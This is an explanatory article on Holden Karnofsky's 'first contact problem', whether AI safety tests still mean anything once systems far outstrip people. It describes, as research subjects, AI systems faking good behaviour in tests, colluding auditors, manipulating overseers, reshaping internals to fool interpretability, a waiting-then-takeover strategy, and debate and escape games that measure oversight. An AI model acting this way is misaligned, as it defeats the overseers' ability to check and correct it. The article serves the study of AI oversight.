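# Karnofsky's first contact problem: judging the safety of AI far more capable than people

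## What is the first contact problem?

The first contact problem is the difficulty of knowing whether methods that keep AI systems safe will still work once those systems are far more capable than people. The name comes from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Open Philanthropy, who joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president. He introduced it in December 2022 in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, as the last of four reasons why an AI system that passes its safety tests might still be dangerous. The name compares the problem to meeting extraterrestrials, because people would have to prepare for minds that nobody has observed and might have very little time to learn once those minds arrived.

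Tests matter so much here because of how developers build AI. They train an artificial neural network, a vast web of adjustable connections, by letting it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts and adjusting the connections so that it does better next time. Nobody writes out the system's behavior line by line, so it can be very good at its tasks while its makers can say little about how it does them. Karnofsky worries that this process could produce systems with aims nobody intended, capable enough to take control of the world to achieve them. AI safety research tries to prevent that, and as long as researchers judge systems mainly by their behavior, their work depends heavily on how strongly a good test result indicates that a system is safe.

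Karnofsky wishes safety research worked the way it does for cars. A company can crash some test cars to get a pretty good idea of what would happen in a real crash. Drivers can try the car where there is little traffic, and a faulty steering wheel will probably show up there. If a defect is missed anyway, the usual result is a handful of accidents and a recall. He thinks drug trials, most software development and most AI research work in much the same way. People can find out whether an AI system turns speech into text, or whether it produces toxic language, by trying it. These methods rely on the test resembling real use and on mistakes being survivable. His four problems are ways those conditions can fail.

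The Lance Armstrong problem is that a system which behaves well can produce the same test results as one which is good at seeming to behave well. Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times and had a reputation for being unusually clean, but investigators later concluded that he had doped throughout his career.

The King Lear problem is that AI systems that behave well under human control may not behave well when they could take control themselves, and nobody can safely test them in that situation. Lear's two older daughters flattered him while he was dividing up his kingdom and showed their contempt for him once they ruled it.

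The lab mice problem is that researchers in 2022 had no AI systems capable enough to deceive and manipulate their supervisors in the way that worried Karnofsky, so they had little to practice on. He compared this to studying human medicine with only mice to experiment on.

Suppose researchers get past all of this and have honest, well-behaved AI that is roughly human-level, along with methods that keep it honest. Roughly human-level means that the AI can do about what people can, with different strengths and weaknesses but no large overall gap. Then AI keeps improving until it reaches what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls superintelligence, with abilities far beyond those of people. Karnofsky says nobody can be too confident that the methods will still work. As far as anyone knows, nothing in the galaxy has ever been vastly more capable than humans in the relevant ways, so researchers have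 no experience to draw on. He compares the problem to first contact with extraterrestrials, and remarks that this barely counts as an analogy.

### Four abilities and the methods they would defeat

Karnofsky imagines four abilities such systems might have. Each would undermine something safety researchers rely on or hope to rely on.

- **Coordinating with each other.** Developers can use AI systems to check other AI systems, for instance by rewarding an auditor for every problem it finds in another system's work. This becomes hopeless if auditor and audited can coordinate well enough to act as one party. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, his follow-up post, Karnofsky describes how it might go: the auditor serves its own unintended aims best by keeping quiet about the most important problems.
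- **Steering people with words.** A system that understood human thinking perfectly would know exactly what to say to get people to do what it wanted. That defeats confinement, the idea of giving an AI nothing but a text channel and leaving people to decide what to act on. For a system like this, permission to send emails would already be vast power.
- **Altering their own internals.** Interpretability research, which Karnofsky calls "digital neuroscience", reads a system's internal workings so that people need not go by behavior alone. If systems can rearrange those workings, the readings will mislead. Developers who discard every system that looks unsafe inside could end up selecting for systems that merely look safe inside. Karnofsky does think this would be quite a bit harder for an AI than ordinary deceptive behavior.
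- **Reasoning in concepts that people cannot grasp.** His example is "glooble", a made-up word for a concept that is incredibly useful for thinking about the world and that humans could not understand with centuries of effort. He does not name the method that this would defeat, but the obvious candidate is human review, where someone reads a plan, asks for the reasons behind it and approves or rejects it. Nobody can weigh a plan whose merits all depend on glooble. Interpretability would suffer too, since a researcher could find the concept inside the network and still have no idea what it meant.

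Karnofsky's concern is a general dynamic in which AI very quickly becomes extremely powerful, strange and hard to deal with, and he says he is not wedded to the details of the list. The dynamic could arise because AI development jumps from weak systems to superintelligent ones. Or progress might be fairly slow, with safety methods working for a long while until the systems become so alien that the methods break down. He thinks the most likely cause is that people choose to move too fast, racing one another while AI speeds up the research.

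An earlier draft of the post seems to have called the problem "blindfolded basketball". The evidence is indirect. It comes from comments on the draft that Nate Soares, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent to Karnofsky. MIRI published them on its blog on March 22, 2023 as *Truth and Advantage*, without the draft. Soares discusses four named problems, and two of them, "King Lear" and "lab mice", have the same names in the final post. He explains "blindfolded basketball" as facing totally new dynamics, such as robust coordination or flaws in the human brain that would let an AI control its operators. These examples match the coordination and persuasion on Karnofsky's published list.

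### Silent failure

Karnofsky fears that AI systems could go from being honest and helpful to only appearing so while they prepare to defeat humanity. A driver finds out when a car's brakes fail, but when the supervision of an AI system fails in this way, the audits still find no problems, the internal readings look normal and the explanations sound sensible, just as they do when the supervision is working. Engineers are less used to this kind of failure than to methods that stop working when conditions change.

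In a July 2025 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky said that if he were an AI that wanted to take over, he would start by doing nothing. He would be as helpful, harmless and honest as possible and wait while people put him in charge of more and more and made AI more powerful of their own accord. Interpretability research might find some signs of deceptive thinking, but he doubted that anyone would have convincing evidence against a system that had never behaved badly. He was talking about AI that cannot yet "do total magic". A system far more capable than people would presumably find it easier to keep appearing safe.

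The problem could also arise without superintelligence. Karnofsky writes that a world with huge numbers of human-level AI systems could be strange and fast-moving enough to pose much the same problem. AI systems are software, so companies can copy them. In the 2025 interview, he estimated that a few months with large numbers of fast, human-like AIs could amount to thousands or even millions of person-years of work. He saw this mainly as a reason for hope, because some of the work could go into safety. But the work could also transform the world that the safety methods were designed for before anyone had rechecked those methods. *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), an earlier interview, also discusses an "AI population explosion" among systems no smarter than humans.

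This version of the problem is less mysterious. People might be able to understand each individual system, but they lack the time to keep up. Slowing down would help with that, but it would help much less with glooble if centuries of effort are not enough to understand it.

### Why waiting does not help

The lab mice problem is also a lack of the right systems to study, but Karnofsky expected it to be temporary. He said in 2022 that by the time AI could cause the trouble he feared, researchers would be able to study that trouble directly, though perhaps in a hurry. By 2025 he thought this had largely happened. Researchers were training "model organisms", AI systems deliberately made to misbehave, and testing remedies on them.

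By Karnofsky's count, AI had for two and a half years been smart enough to be worth studying but not yet so smart that nobody could catch it misbehaving. Many people had expected no such period. He recalled an old chart, used by Bostrom among others, that put the "village idiot" and Einstein so close together on a scale of intelligence that AI would pass both almost at once. He now considered that chart falsified.

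The first contact problem offers no comparable opportunity, because the systems researchers would need to study are far more capable than people, and the first of them may already be dangerous. Nobody can build a few superintelligent systems, watch what goes wrong and be sure of being able to recall them. In the interview, Karnofsky was fairly relaxed about getting useful work out of human-level AI, but he found it harder to be optimistic about "super hypercapable AI", which might see people the way people see ants.

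### The eight-year-old heir

A thought experiment by the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra combines all four problems. In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Cotra (2021) asks the reader to imagine being eight years old and inheriting a trillion-dollar company, with no trusted adult to turn to. The child has to hire someone to run the company, manage the money and make the decisions that a parent would make. The child has no résumés or references and must rely on whatever interview or work trial they can come up with. Some applicants are "saints", who really want to help. Others are "sycophants", who will do whatever pleases the child in the short run, or "schemers", who want the company's wealth and power for their own purposes.

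Cotra considers tests the child might try. Asking candidates to explain their strategy does not work, because an eight-year-old cannot tell a good strategy from a bad one that sounds good. If the child picks whoever makes decisions most like their own, the company will be run either as an eight-year-old would run it or by a schemer who was pretending to agree with the child. A long trial period looks more promising, but a sycophant and a schemer would both try to keep the child happy until it ended.

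Karnofsky maps his problems onto the story. Candidates can lie in the interview or fake success in the trial (the Lance Armstrong problem), and their bad intentions may surface only once they have the job (the King Lear problem). A child who wanted to practice before inheriting would have trouble simulating any of this (the lab mice problem). The first contact problem is that an eight-year-old has little grasp of the adult world, including what they ought to be thinking about. It differs in kind from the others because someone could warn the child to watch out for liars, but a child who has never heard of a mortgage won't think to ask a candidate about one.

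Cotra reports that optimists find the analogy too anthropomorphic, because they expect advanced AI to behave more like a tool, or to act largely out of habit, without any long-term goals to scheme for. If they are right, there may be no schemers among the applicants, but the child still couldn't tell whether the company was being run well.

The story understates the problem in one respect. Adults have been hiring chief executives for a long time and have some idea of how often a good interview comes before a disaster, even if the child can't consult that record. No such record exists for minds far beyond the human level.

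### What a passed test is worth

A little arithmetic shows how much the missing record matters. The example is not Karnofsky's, and its numbers are invented. Say a developer starts out 80% confident that a system is safe, and a safe system passes the safety test 99% of the time. Write *u* for the chance that an unsafe system passes. After a pass, Bayes' rule gives the developer's new confidence:

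$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.80 \times 0.99}{0.80 \times 0.99 + 0.20 \times u}$$

If unsafe systems pass only 20% of the time, confidence rises to about 95%. If they pass 99% of the time, it stays at 80%, and the developer has learned nothing. The test is the same in both cases and so is the result. Repeating the test (and treating each run as independent) makes the difference starker:

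| Chance that an unsafe system passes | Confidence after one pass | After two passes | After very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Either of these, with even odds | 87% | 88% | 89% |

So the answer depends mainly on *u*, which people would normally estimate from past cases. Carmakers can compare crash tests with what later happens on the road. For human-level AI, researchers can train model organisms that they know to be unsafe, run the test on them and count how many pass. There are no past cases of a mind far more capable than ours, and a count from weaker systems could be badly misleading because a more capable system may be better at beating the test.

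The last row of the table shows the confidence of a developer who does not know *u* and gives equal weight to the possibilities. Confidence rises, then levels off at 89%, because repeated passes rule out only the unsafe systems that the test can catch. A different guess about the odds would change this limit, and repeating the same test cannot show which guess was right.

Vincent Conitzer and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about today's testing in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*. They hold that evaluations stay informative about how a system will behave in deployment only if the designers allow for AI that understands its circumstances and reasons strategically. With such a system, *u* depends on what the system has worked out about the test, rather than being a fixed property of the test as it would be for a car.

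### How likely Karnofsky thinks it is

Karnofsky claims only that safety methods could fail on superintelligent AI. He notes that some people find this concern ridiculous and others seem to consider such a failure extremely likely, and he is not sympathetic to high confidence either way. His example of someone confident that the methods will fail is Soares. Soares expects what he calls a "sharp left turn", in which AI capabilities take off, alignment (pursuing what the developers intend) fails to keep pace, and many of the existing safeguards break.

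Karnofsky writes in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* that one of his two biggest disagreements with Soares and Soares's MIRI colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky is over the likelihood of such a turn, and of the massive gap it would open between AI systems and their supervisors. But his best guess is still a takeoff that is "explosively fast" by any normal standard, though not quite overnight. He also has little sympathy for anyone who puts the odds of AI taking over from humans below 10% or above 90%.

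Three and a half years after Karnofsky's post, the evidence that would narrow that range was still missing. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, thought in June 2026 that AI companies' alignment plans might work. But he saw no compelling evidence that they would keep working as systems went from human-level to superhuman, according to Tom Reed's write-up of an interview with him.

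## How alien are today's AI systems?

Karnofsky compares future AI systems to extraterrestrials, so experiments on current systems can't settle whether he is right. But early versions of his four abilities might already be visible, and it matters whether they look like stronger versions of human abilities or like something people have no experience with.

### Persuasion, control of internals and coordination

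In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. On average, a conversation moved people's views by about 9 points on a 100-point scale compared with a control group. The most persuasive setup moved them by about 16. That is a lot for one conversation, but the way it worked seems fairly ordinary. The more persuasive models used more factual claims and got more of them wrong. Tailoring the message to the individual added little. A human lobbyist with a huge memory and few scruples might do much the same. These results don't suggest the perfect grasp of human thinking that Karnofsky imagined.

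A system that rearranges its internals to mislead researchers would first need some access to those internals. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic looked for such access in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. With the pattern injected at the best place and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it gave no false alarms in 100 control runs. In another test, Lindsey told models to copy out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. The aquarium pattern was stronger than when the models were told not to think about aquariums.

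So these models had a little control over their own internal activity, though far less than they would need to hide a plan. Some safety researchers are relying on that gap. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argues that a more capable model can get better at putting on an act in evaluations without clearly getting better at not thinking about the act. This is one of his main reasons for wanting more interpretability research. Interpretability would lose this advantage if models gained fine control over their internal activity.

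Experiments in which AI models judge other models have generally found favoritism, which can occur without any coordination between them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges give higher scores to models that make mistakes similar to their own, and that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve. An AI system used to audit another may therefore miss the errors it would have made itself. Human experts who went to the same school can have this problem too, which makes it much more familiar than a secret alliance between AI systems.

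All of these figures come from models that are now well behind the best ones, so they are better read as a lower bound than as current estimates.

### What would make a concept alien?

The fourth ability, reasoning in concepts like "glooble", best justifies the comparison with extraterrestrials. People can't describe an idea that nobody is able to have, or plan for it, as they can with superhuman persuasion.

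*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) also separates out several weaker senses of "alien". An AI system may have an unfamiliar origin and an odd mix of strengths, which is roughly what OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki means by calling advanced AI an "alien mind". It may have goals that people don't share but could describe. Or it may produce ideas that no human was likely to come up with, but that people can follow once someone writes them down. A system could be alien in all these ways without using any concept that people can't grasp.

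Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the stronger sense with sets. Let $C_M$ be the concepts a machine uses and $C_H$ the concepts its human interpreter has. The difference, $C_M \setminus C_H$, contains every machine concept that the human lacks. Some of these are merely unfamiliar, and a person could pick them up with effort, a translation or a good explanation. Write $T$ for that group. The alien concepts are what remains:

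$$C_A = (C_M \setminus C_H) \setminus T$$

For Cotra's eight-year-old heir, "mortgage" is outside $C_H$ but inside $T$, because a patient adult could explain it. "Glooble" would be in $C_A$. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require that an alien concept affect what the machine computes, since people can understand the machine's behavior without knowing a concept that makes no difference to it.

The difficult part of the definition is deciding where $T$ ends, which depends on how much effort counts. If an AI system's plan would take ten years of study to understand, a philosopher would call its concepts translatable, but they might as well be alien to a supervisor who has to approve the plan by Friday. Concepts that take far less time to understand than Karnofsky's centuries would still be enough to defeat most kinds of human review.

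Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hope that $C_A$ is empty or unimportant "Explanatory Optimism". The strong version is that people can understand everything important to the behavior of any intelligence within some class, given enough time and the right tools. The weak version is that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer both as conjectures, without arguing for either or defining the class, but they think interpretability research depends on at least the weak version.

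The conjecture draws on computer science, where any general-purpose computer can in principle simulate any other. By analogy, perhaps any mind that can explain things well enough can understand any other such mind. But a simulation can take a very long time, so even a proof of the conjecture might not help a supervisor with a deadline.

### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

Chess has so far been the best place to look for evidence, because machines have played it far better than people for many years. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so it had as good a chance as any system to develop its own approach to chess.

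In the Cold Takes post, Karnofsky used AlphaZero as an example of how opaque neural networks are, saying that nobody can look inside its code and find ideas such as controlling the center of the board. This was a little too pessimistic. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) trained simple statistical models, known as probes, to predict human chess concepts from the network's internal activity. The probes predicted many of the concepts accurately. A system seems able to arrive at some human ideas just because they are useful for the task, without copying them from people.

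In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report more mixed results from a different chess network, which plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as center control and knight outposts with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which do more to produce the strong play, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. Lomasov and colleagues describe this as a drift toward alien representations. The results do show a drift away from those particular human concepts, but they don't establish that the deeper layers' representations are alien. Those layers might contain ideas that people could learn but haven't yet named.

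Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas of that kind. To find where in the network these might be, they first fed it 17,184 positions and compared its internal activity on AlphaZero's own games with its activity on games between grandmasters. In two of the later layers, the activity was more varied for AlphaZero's games, in that describing it took more independent directions. This suggested that those layers held something that human play doesn't bring out.

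To extract individual concepts, they used the fact that AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before it moves. For a given position, the search produces one preferred line of play and several worse ones. Each position along a line causes some pattern of activity $z$ in the network. The researchers looked for a direction $v$ in that activity that is more strongly present at every step $t$ of the preferred line (+) than at the same step of each worse line $j$ (−):

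$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^{+} \ge v^\top z_{t,j}^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \text{ and } j$$

Minimizing the sum of the absolute values in $v$ keeps the direction simple by making most of its entries zero. When a plan works by preventing something, the inequality is reversed. The method doesn't require anyone to specify which concept to look for, which is a big advantage over probes.

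Most of the candidate concepts this method produces are useless, so the researchers applied two filters. The first was teachability. They trained a second network, which had not learned the concept, on positions that illustrate it, and kept the concept only if that network got better at other positions of the same kind. The second was novelty: the direction had to carry information found in AlphaZero's games and missing from human ones.

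In one position that passed, White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened black king, and most players would capture a pawn with a rook and attack. AlphaZero pulls the queen back and starts regrouping on the other side of the board. This plan is slow and takes the pressure off the king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept very roughly as maneuvering pieces across the whole board, and warn that any short label oversimplifies it.

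They then tried to teach such concepts to four top grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player solved puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The score was the share of puzzles in which the player found AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues reported in their 2023 preprint that the four players improved from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%.

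The tests were small. The percentages fit 12 puzzles for three of the players and 16 for the fourth, which would mean the players solved five, three, two and one more puzzles than before. All four got the lesson, so we can't tell how much they would have improved from practice alone. Schut and colleagues call the work preliminary and a proof of concept. Still, the players' comments suggested that they understood and appreciated the plans.

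So at least some superhuman concepts seem to be learnable from examples, without anyone having to define them. In the notation above, these concepts were outside $C_H$ and inside $T$.

The study can't show that all superhuman concepts are like this, because the researchers deliberately discarded the ones that a student network failed to learn. This teachability filter removed 97.6% of the candidates it was applied to. That figure depends on which network played the student, and many candidates may have been noise, so it doesn't measure the share of AlphaZero's ideas that are beyond human reach. But if AlphaZero does have a glooble, this filter would have removed it.

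Chess was a favorable setting in other ways too. The students were among the world's best human players, and Schut and colleagues chose them partly because the concepts were likely to be just within their reach. The concepts were often familiar ideas, combined or applied in ways that break the usual human rules of thumb. Chess ideas can also be tested, as mathematical ideas can when a computer can check the proof. A grandmaster who doubts AlphaZero's queen retreat can play the position out and see who wins, but someone reviewing a plan to reorganize the economy can't test it that way.

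### New words and unreadable distinctions

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose new words for any concepts that machines have and people lack. They think interpretability researchers are too quick to use familiar labels. For example, a researcher might find something in a network that roughly tracks whether a text is positive or negative, call it "sentiment", and stop asking how it differs from what people mean by sentiment. A new word would remind researchers that the concept is the machine's and that they have yet to work out exactly what it means.

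They also showed how to add such words to a language model. They trained the numerical representation of a new word, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, until prompts containing that word had the desired effect. One new word controlled the length of the model's answers and another made them more varied. Both words convey human concepts to the model, which is easier than conveying the model's concepts to people. A third word stood for the model's own notion of a good answer, so that people could use it in a prompt and examine the results.

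Hewitt and colleagues don't expect the problem to go away as models improve. They argue that the overlap between human and machine concepts may have grown while machines were catching up with people, but will probably shrink again as machines surpass them. They also say that being able to refer to a concept, as we can with the word "glooble", is not the same as understanding it.

Pierucci and colleagues' paper centers on the difference between referring to something and understanding it. Researchers can locate a pattern inside a model, find out which inputs activate it, strengthen or suppress it and measure what changes, without being able to say what it means. As a hypothetical example, one pattern might respond to a deceptive promise in a conversation, an unexpected cadence in a piece of music and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. The pattern may represent something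 more precise that only partly overlaps with the obvious label, "broken expectation". Pierucci and colleagues describe how to search for such patterns but do not report finding one.

Knowing where a pattern is could be useful for safety even if nobody knows what it means. If the pattern reliably shows up before a system does something harmful, it can trigger an alarm. But people can make that connection only after seeing the harmful behavior a number of times, so the alarm depends on the same missing record as the safety tests.

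Pierucci and colleagues also argue formally that there are more possible distinctions inside a model than people can describe. They treat every set of internal states as a possible distinction between the states in the set and all the others. If there are infinitely many states, Cantor's theorem implies that there are uncountably many such sets. Any language has only countably many finite descriptions, so some of the sets have no description. Real networks have a finite number of states, $N$, and therefore $2^N$ possible distinctions. Each of these can in principle be described, if only by listing the states it includes, but nearly all the lists would be far too long to use.

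The argument counts possible distinctions but does not show that trained models use any that people cannot grasp. A panel of ten light switches has 1,024 states and so $2^{1024}$ possible distinctions, a number with more than 300 digits, but that is no reason to think it has alien thoughts. Pierucci and colleagues accept that almost all of a model's possible distinctions are arbitrary and mean nothing to the model, and they leave open, as a question for experiments, whether any of the meaningful ones are beyond human understanding.

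They are more persuasive about why experiments haven't found any yet. Most interpretability methods start with a human concept and look for something in the network that matches it, and researchers tend to credit even the more open-ended methods for results that people can label. Researchers who search this way will mostly find familiar things, whatever else the network contains. The human concepts found in AlphaZero are therefore less reassuring, but they still offer some reassurance, because the probes could have failed to find them.

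### The case against the comparison

Extraterrestrials would have evolved separately from us, with no reason to resemble us. A language model learns by predicting enormous amounts of human writing, and its developers then train it further on human instructions and preferences. Pierucci and colleagues themselves expect this training to create a large overlap between the model's concepts and human ones.

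Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to play many characters from the text it is trained on, much as a novelist can, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, a person chatting with an AI system is dealing with something like a character in a story, and can reason about it roughly as people reason about each other. This would explain some behavior that is otherwise strange in software. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude once promised to bring employees their snacks itself, and described the blazer and tie it would have on. An AI system has no useful reason to claim it owns a blazer, but a human character might say such a thing.

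If the persona selection model is right and complete, people have been preparing for this sort of first contact all their lives by dealing with other people. Marks and colleagues leave open whether it is complete. Something other than the Assistant might drive part of a model's behavior. In the most extreme possibility they discuss, the underlying network is itself an agent that only plays the Assistant, and its psychology could be very alien.

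The other big difference is that AI developers have every number in their networks, whereas visiting extraterrestrials probably wouldn't give us a complete copy of their brains. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that developers can also repeat an experiment exactly or change any part of the network with complete precision, and compare this to being a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell. Cotra's eight-year-old would have a much easier time if they could interview the same candidate a thousand times, wiping the candidate's memory after each interview. A biologist with that knowledge might still not understand the animal, and researchers with full access to neural networks still don't understand most of what the networks do. But this access is an enormous advantage over listening for radio signals, and Karnofsky's comparison leaves it out.

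In November 2025, a few months before Marks and colleagues published their account, Hubinger gave a reason to doubt that the human resemblance will last. He imagines four personas that training might bring out. Two behave like AIs from fiction, one well-intentioned and one not. The other two, again one well-intentioned and one not, behave as the model guesses a real superintelligence would. A weak model can attempt any of the four, but its guess about superintelligence will be poor, so imitating one won't help it succeed at its tasks, and training favors the fictional characters. As models improve, the guess gets better, and at some point imitating a superintelligence becomes the more successful strategy and training starts to favor it.

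The argument is compatible with the persona selection model. The system could still be playing a character, but no longer one that people know from books or from life. The character would start from the human speculation about superintelligence that the model has read, and further training would then keep whatever worked, whether or not a human had ever thought of it. Hubinger has no experiment showing that this switch happens. He thinks that most of the misbehavior researchers have caught so far, such as blackmail, comes from something close to the fictional villain, which is over the top and fairly easy to spot. A villain based on a good guess about superintelligence would presumably avoid anything as obvious as blackmail.

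## Can people check a system more capable than themselves?

Much of today's safety work depends on a person who can read what a model did and tell whether something is wrong with it. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger calls this having ground truth. Developers who have it can find a bad transcript, change the training, and read new transcripts to see whether the change helped. This stops working once a model's work is too complex for the reader to follow or its faults are too subtle to catch. Developers would then have to get alignment right without knowing whether they had succeeded, which Hubinger calls "one-shotting" it. He suspects that the best evidence for a training method would come from trying it beforehand on model organisms.

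In November 2025, Karnofsky judged that models had not yet become too capable for people to check. Some transcripts contained so much work by the model that reviewers wanted an AI system's help, but none of that work was too difficult for a person to follow.

By late 2026 this was harder to say with confidence. On October 6, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently nobody had yet understood more than a few of the proofs, if that. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working toward the conjecture for as long as they had known each other. She found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help and called the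 code at the center of the proof "alien craziness".

That was a first reaction on the evening of the release, and Moshkovitz blamed much of the trouble on terrible writing. She made some progress by asking an AI model to piece together claims from different parts of the paper. Mathematicians may understand the proof well in a year. So Hubinger was probably still right in the sense that models weren't doing anything people could never follow. But he had also said that people could understand what models were doing by reviewing it directly, and an expert with years of preparation could not understand this proof that way that evening.

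### Letting two AI systems argue

Scalable oversight is the search for methods by which a weaker judge, often with AI help, can supervise a stronger system. One well-known method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed in 2018. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, ran it like this:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question and instructions to defend opposite answers.
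2. One of them argues for its answer and the other responds. Each can see everything that either has said so far.
3. They continue for three rounds of arguments and rebuttals.
4. A judge, who has not seen the source material behind the question, reads the transcript and picks a winner.

Debate could help Cotra's eight-year-old heir by raising questions a child wouldn't think to ask. If two candidates are competing for the job, one has a strong reason to mention that the other plans to mortgage the company's headquarters. The child still has to decide whom to believe. Proponents of debate hope this is easier than judging a single candidate with no opponent, because a liar has to keep the whole story consistent while an equally able opponent looks for contradictions.

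There is some evidence that debate helps judges reach the right answer. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reviews earlier experiments that compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI system argues for one answer and takes the judge's questions. When the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, both human and AI judges were more accurate with debate. Many of the human judges' mistakes happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent could have pointed out.

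Debate only works if the debaters are real opponents, though. Engels and colleagues note that advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge, which is the kind of coordination Karnofsky worries about. Some positions may also be easier to argue for, whether or not they are true.

### What a capability gap does to the odds

Engels and colleagues wanted to know how quickly oversight gets worse as the capability gap grows. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the overseen system's rating is higher than the overseer's by some gap, the overseer's chance of winning is

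$$P(\text{overseer wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{\text{gap}/400}}$$

With no gap, the overseer has a 50% chance of winning. At a gap of 200 points, $10^{0.5}$ is about 3.16, so the overseer wins about 24% of the time. At 400 points, the chance is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

The researchers had language models play four games in which one side tried to get away with something and the other tried to stop it. They gave each model two ratings per game, one as the overseer and one as the system being overseen. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer.

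The formula uses ratings for the particular game, so a 400-point gap in general ability doesn't necessarily give the overseer a 9% chance of winning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the overseer has a 100-point advantage in the game when the players are equally capable, and that the overseen system gains only half a point in the game for each extra point of general ability. A system 400 points ahead in general ability then gains 200 points in the game, which the overseer's advantage reduces to a 100-point lead, and the overseer wins 36% of the time.

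| Game | The overseer's task | Role that gained more from general ability | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify and vote out a secret enemy among them | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious change to a program | Overseen system | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Overseer | 9.4% |

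The researchers projected the success rates from lines fitted to the results. The projections also allow for oversight in stages, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage had to succeed for the oversight to succeed, and the researchers picked the number of stages that gave the best odds.

Debate seems to do far better than the other games, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time, while a random player in the other games almost never wins. The more encouraging result for debate is that more capable judges generally did better, while more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. In Backdoor Code, greater capability helped the attackers. Stronger models were more likely to produce a backdoor that worked, though their working backdoors were no harder to detect.

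A gap of 400 points is also larger than any the researchers tested. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points. The researchers expect the lines to flatten eventually, as they do in tic-tac-toe once both players play perfectly, but the estimates assume that this hasn't happened yet. The lines give very little idea of what would happen with a superintelligence.

There are other reasons to doubt that the games resemble real oversight. The models tried to deceive because they were prompted to. Their backdoors were often obvious to people, whereas a real attacker might spread one across several files. In Wargames, a third model narrated events and decided whether the AI had escaped, so the AI could succeed by persuading the narrator, which is quite different from actually escaping. The narrator also often reused the same character, a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma,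 who seems to come from a chatbot site. The AI was trying to manipulate her in 12% of the transcripts.

The biggest difference is that the researchers always knew the right answer, such as who the secret enemy was or which program had the backdoor, so they could count how often the overseer won. Without ground truth, nobody can count that. An overseer who was losing nine times out of ten might see only a long run of passed checks.

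### Proofs that nobody has to understand

Mathematics offers the best case for checking something without understanding it. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s, as Aaronson reported in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

The theorem concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ in the bottom row, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. For larger tables, both are sums of an enormous number of products, and they differ only in that the permanent has no minus signs. The determinant nevertheless has a shortcut that makes it quick to compute. The theorem says that the permanent has none: no scheme of additions and multiplications can compute it for an $n \times n$ table with a number of operations that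 grows only as fast as some fixed power of $n$. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that the number must be at least

$$2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$$

where $\Omega$ allows for a constant factor in the exponent. A fixed power $n^k$ equals $2^{k \log n}$ (with logarithms to base 2), and however large $k$ is, $(\log n)^{4/3}$ eventually outgrows $k \log n$.

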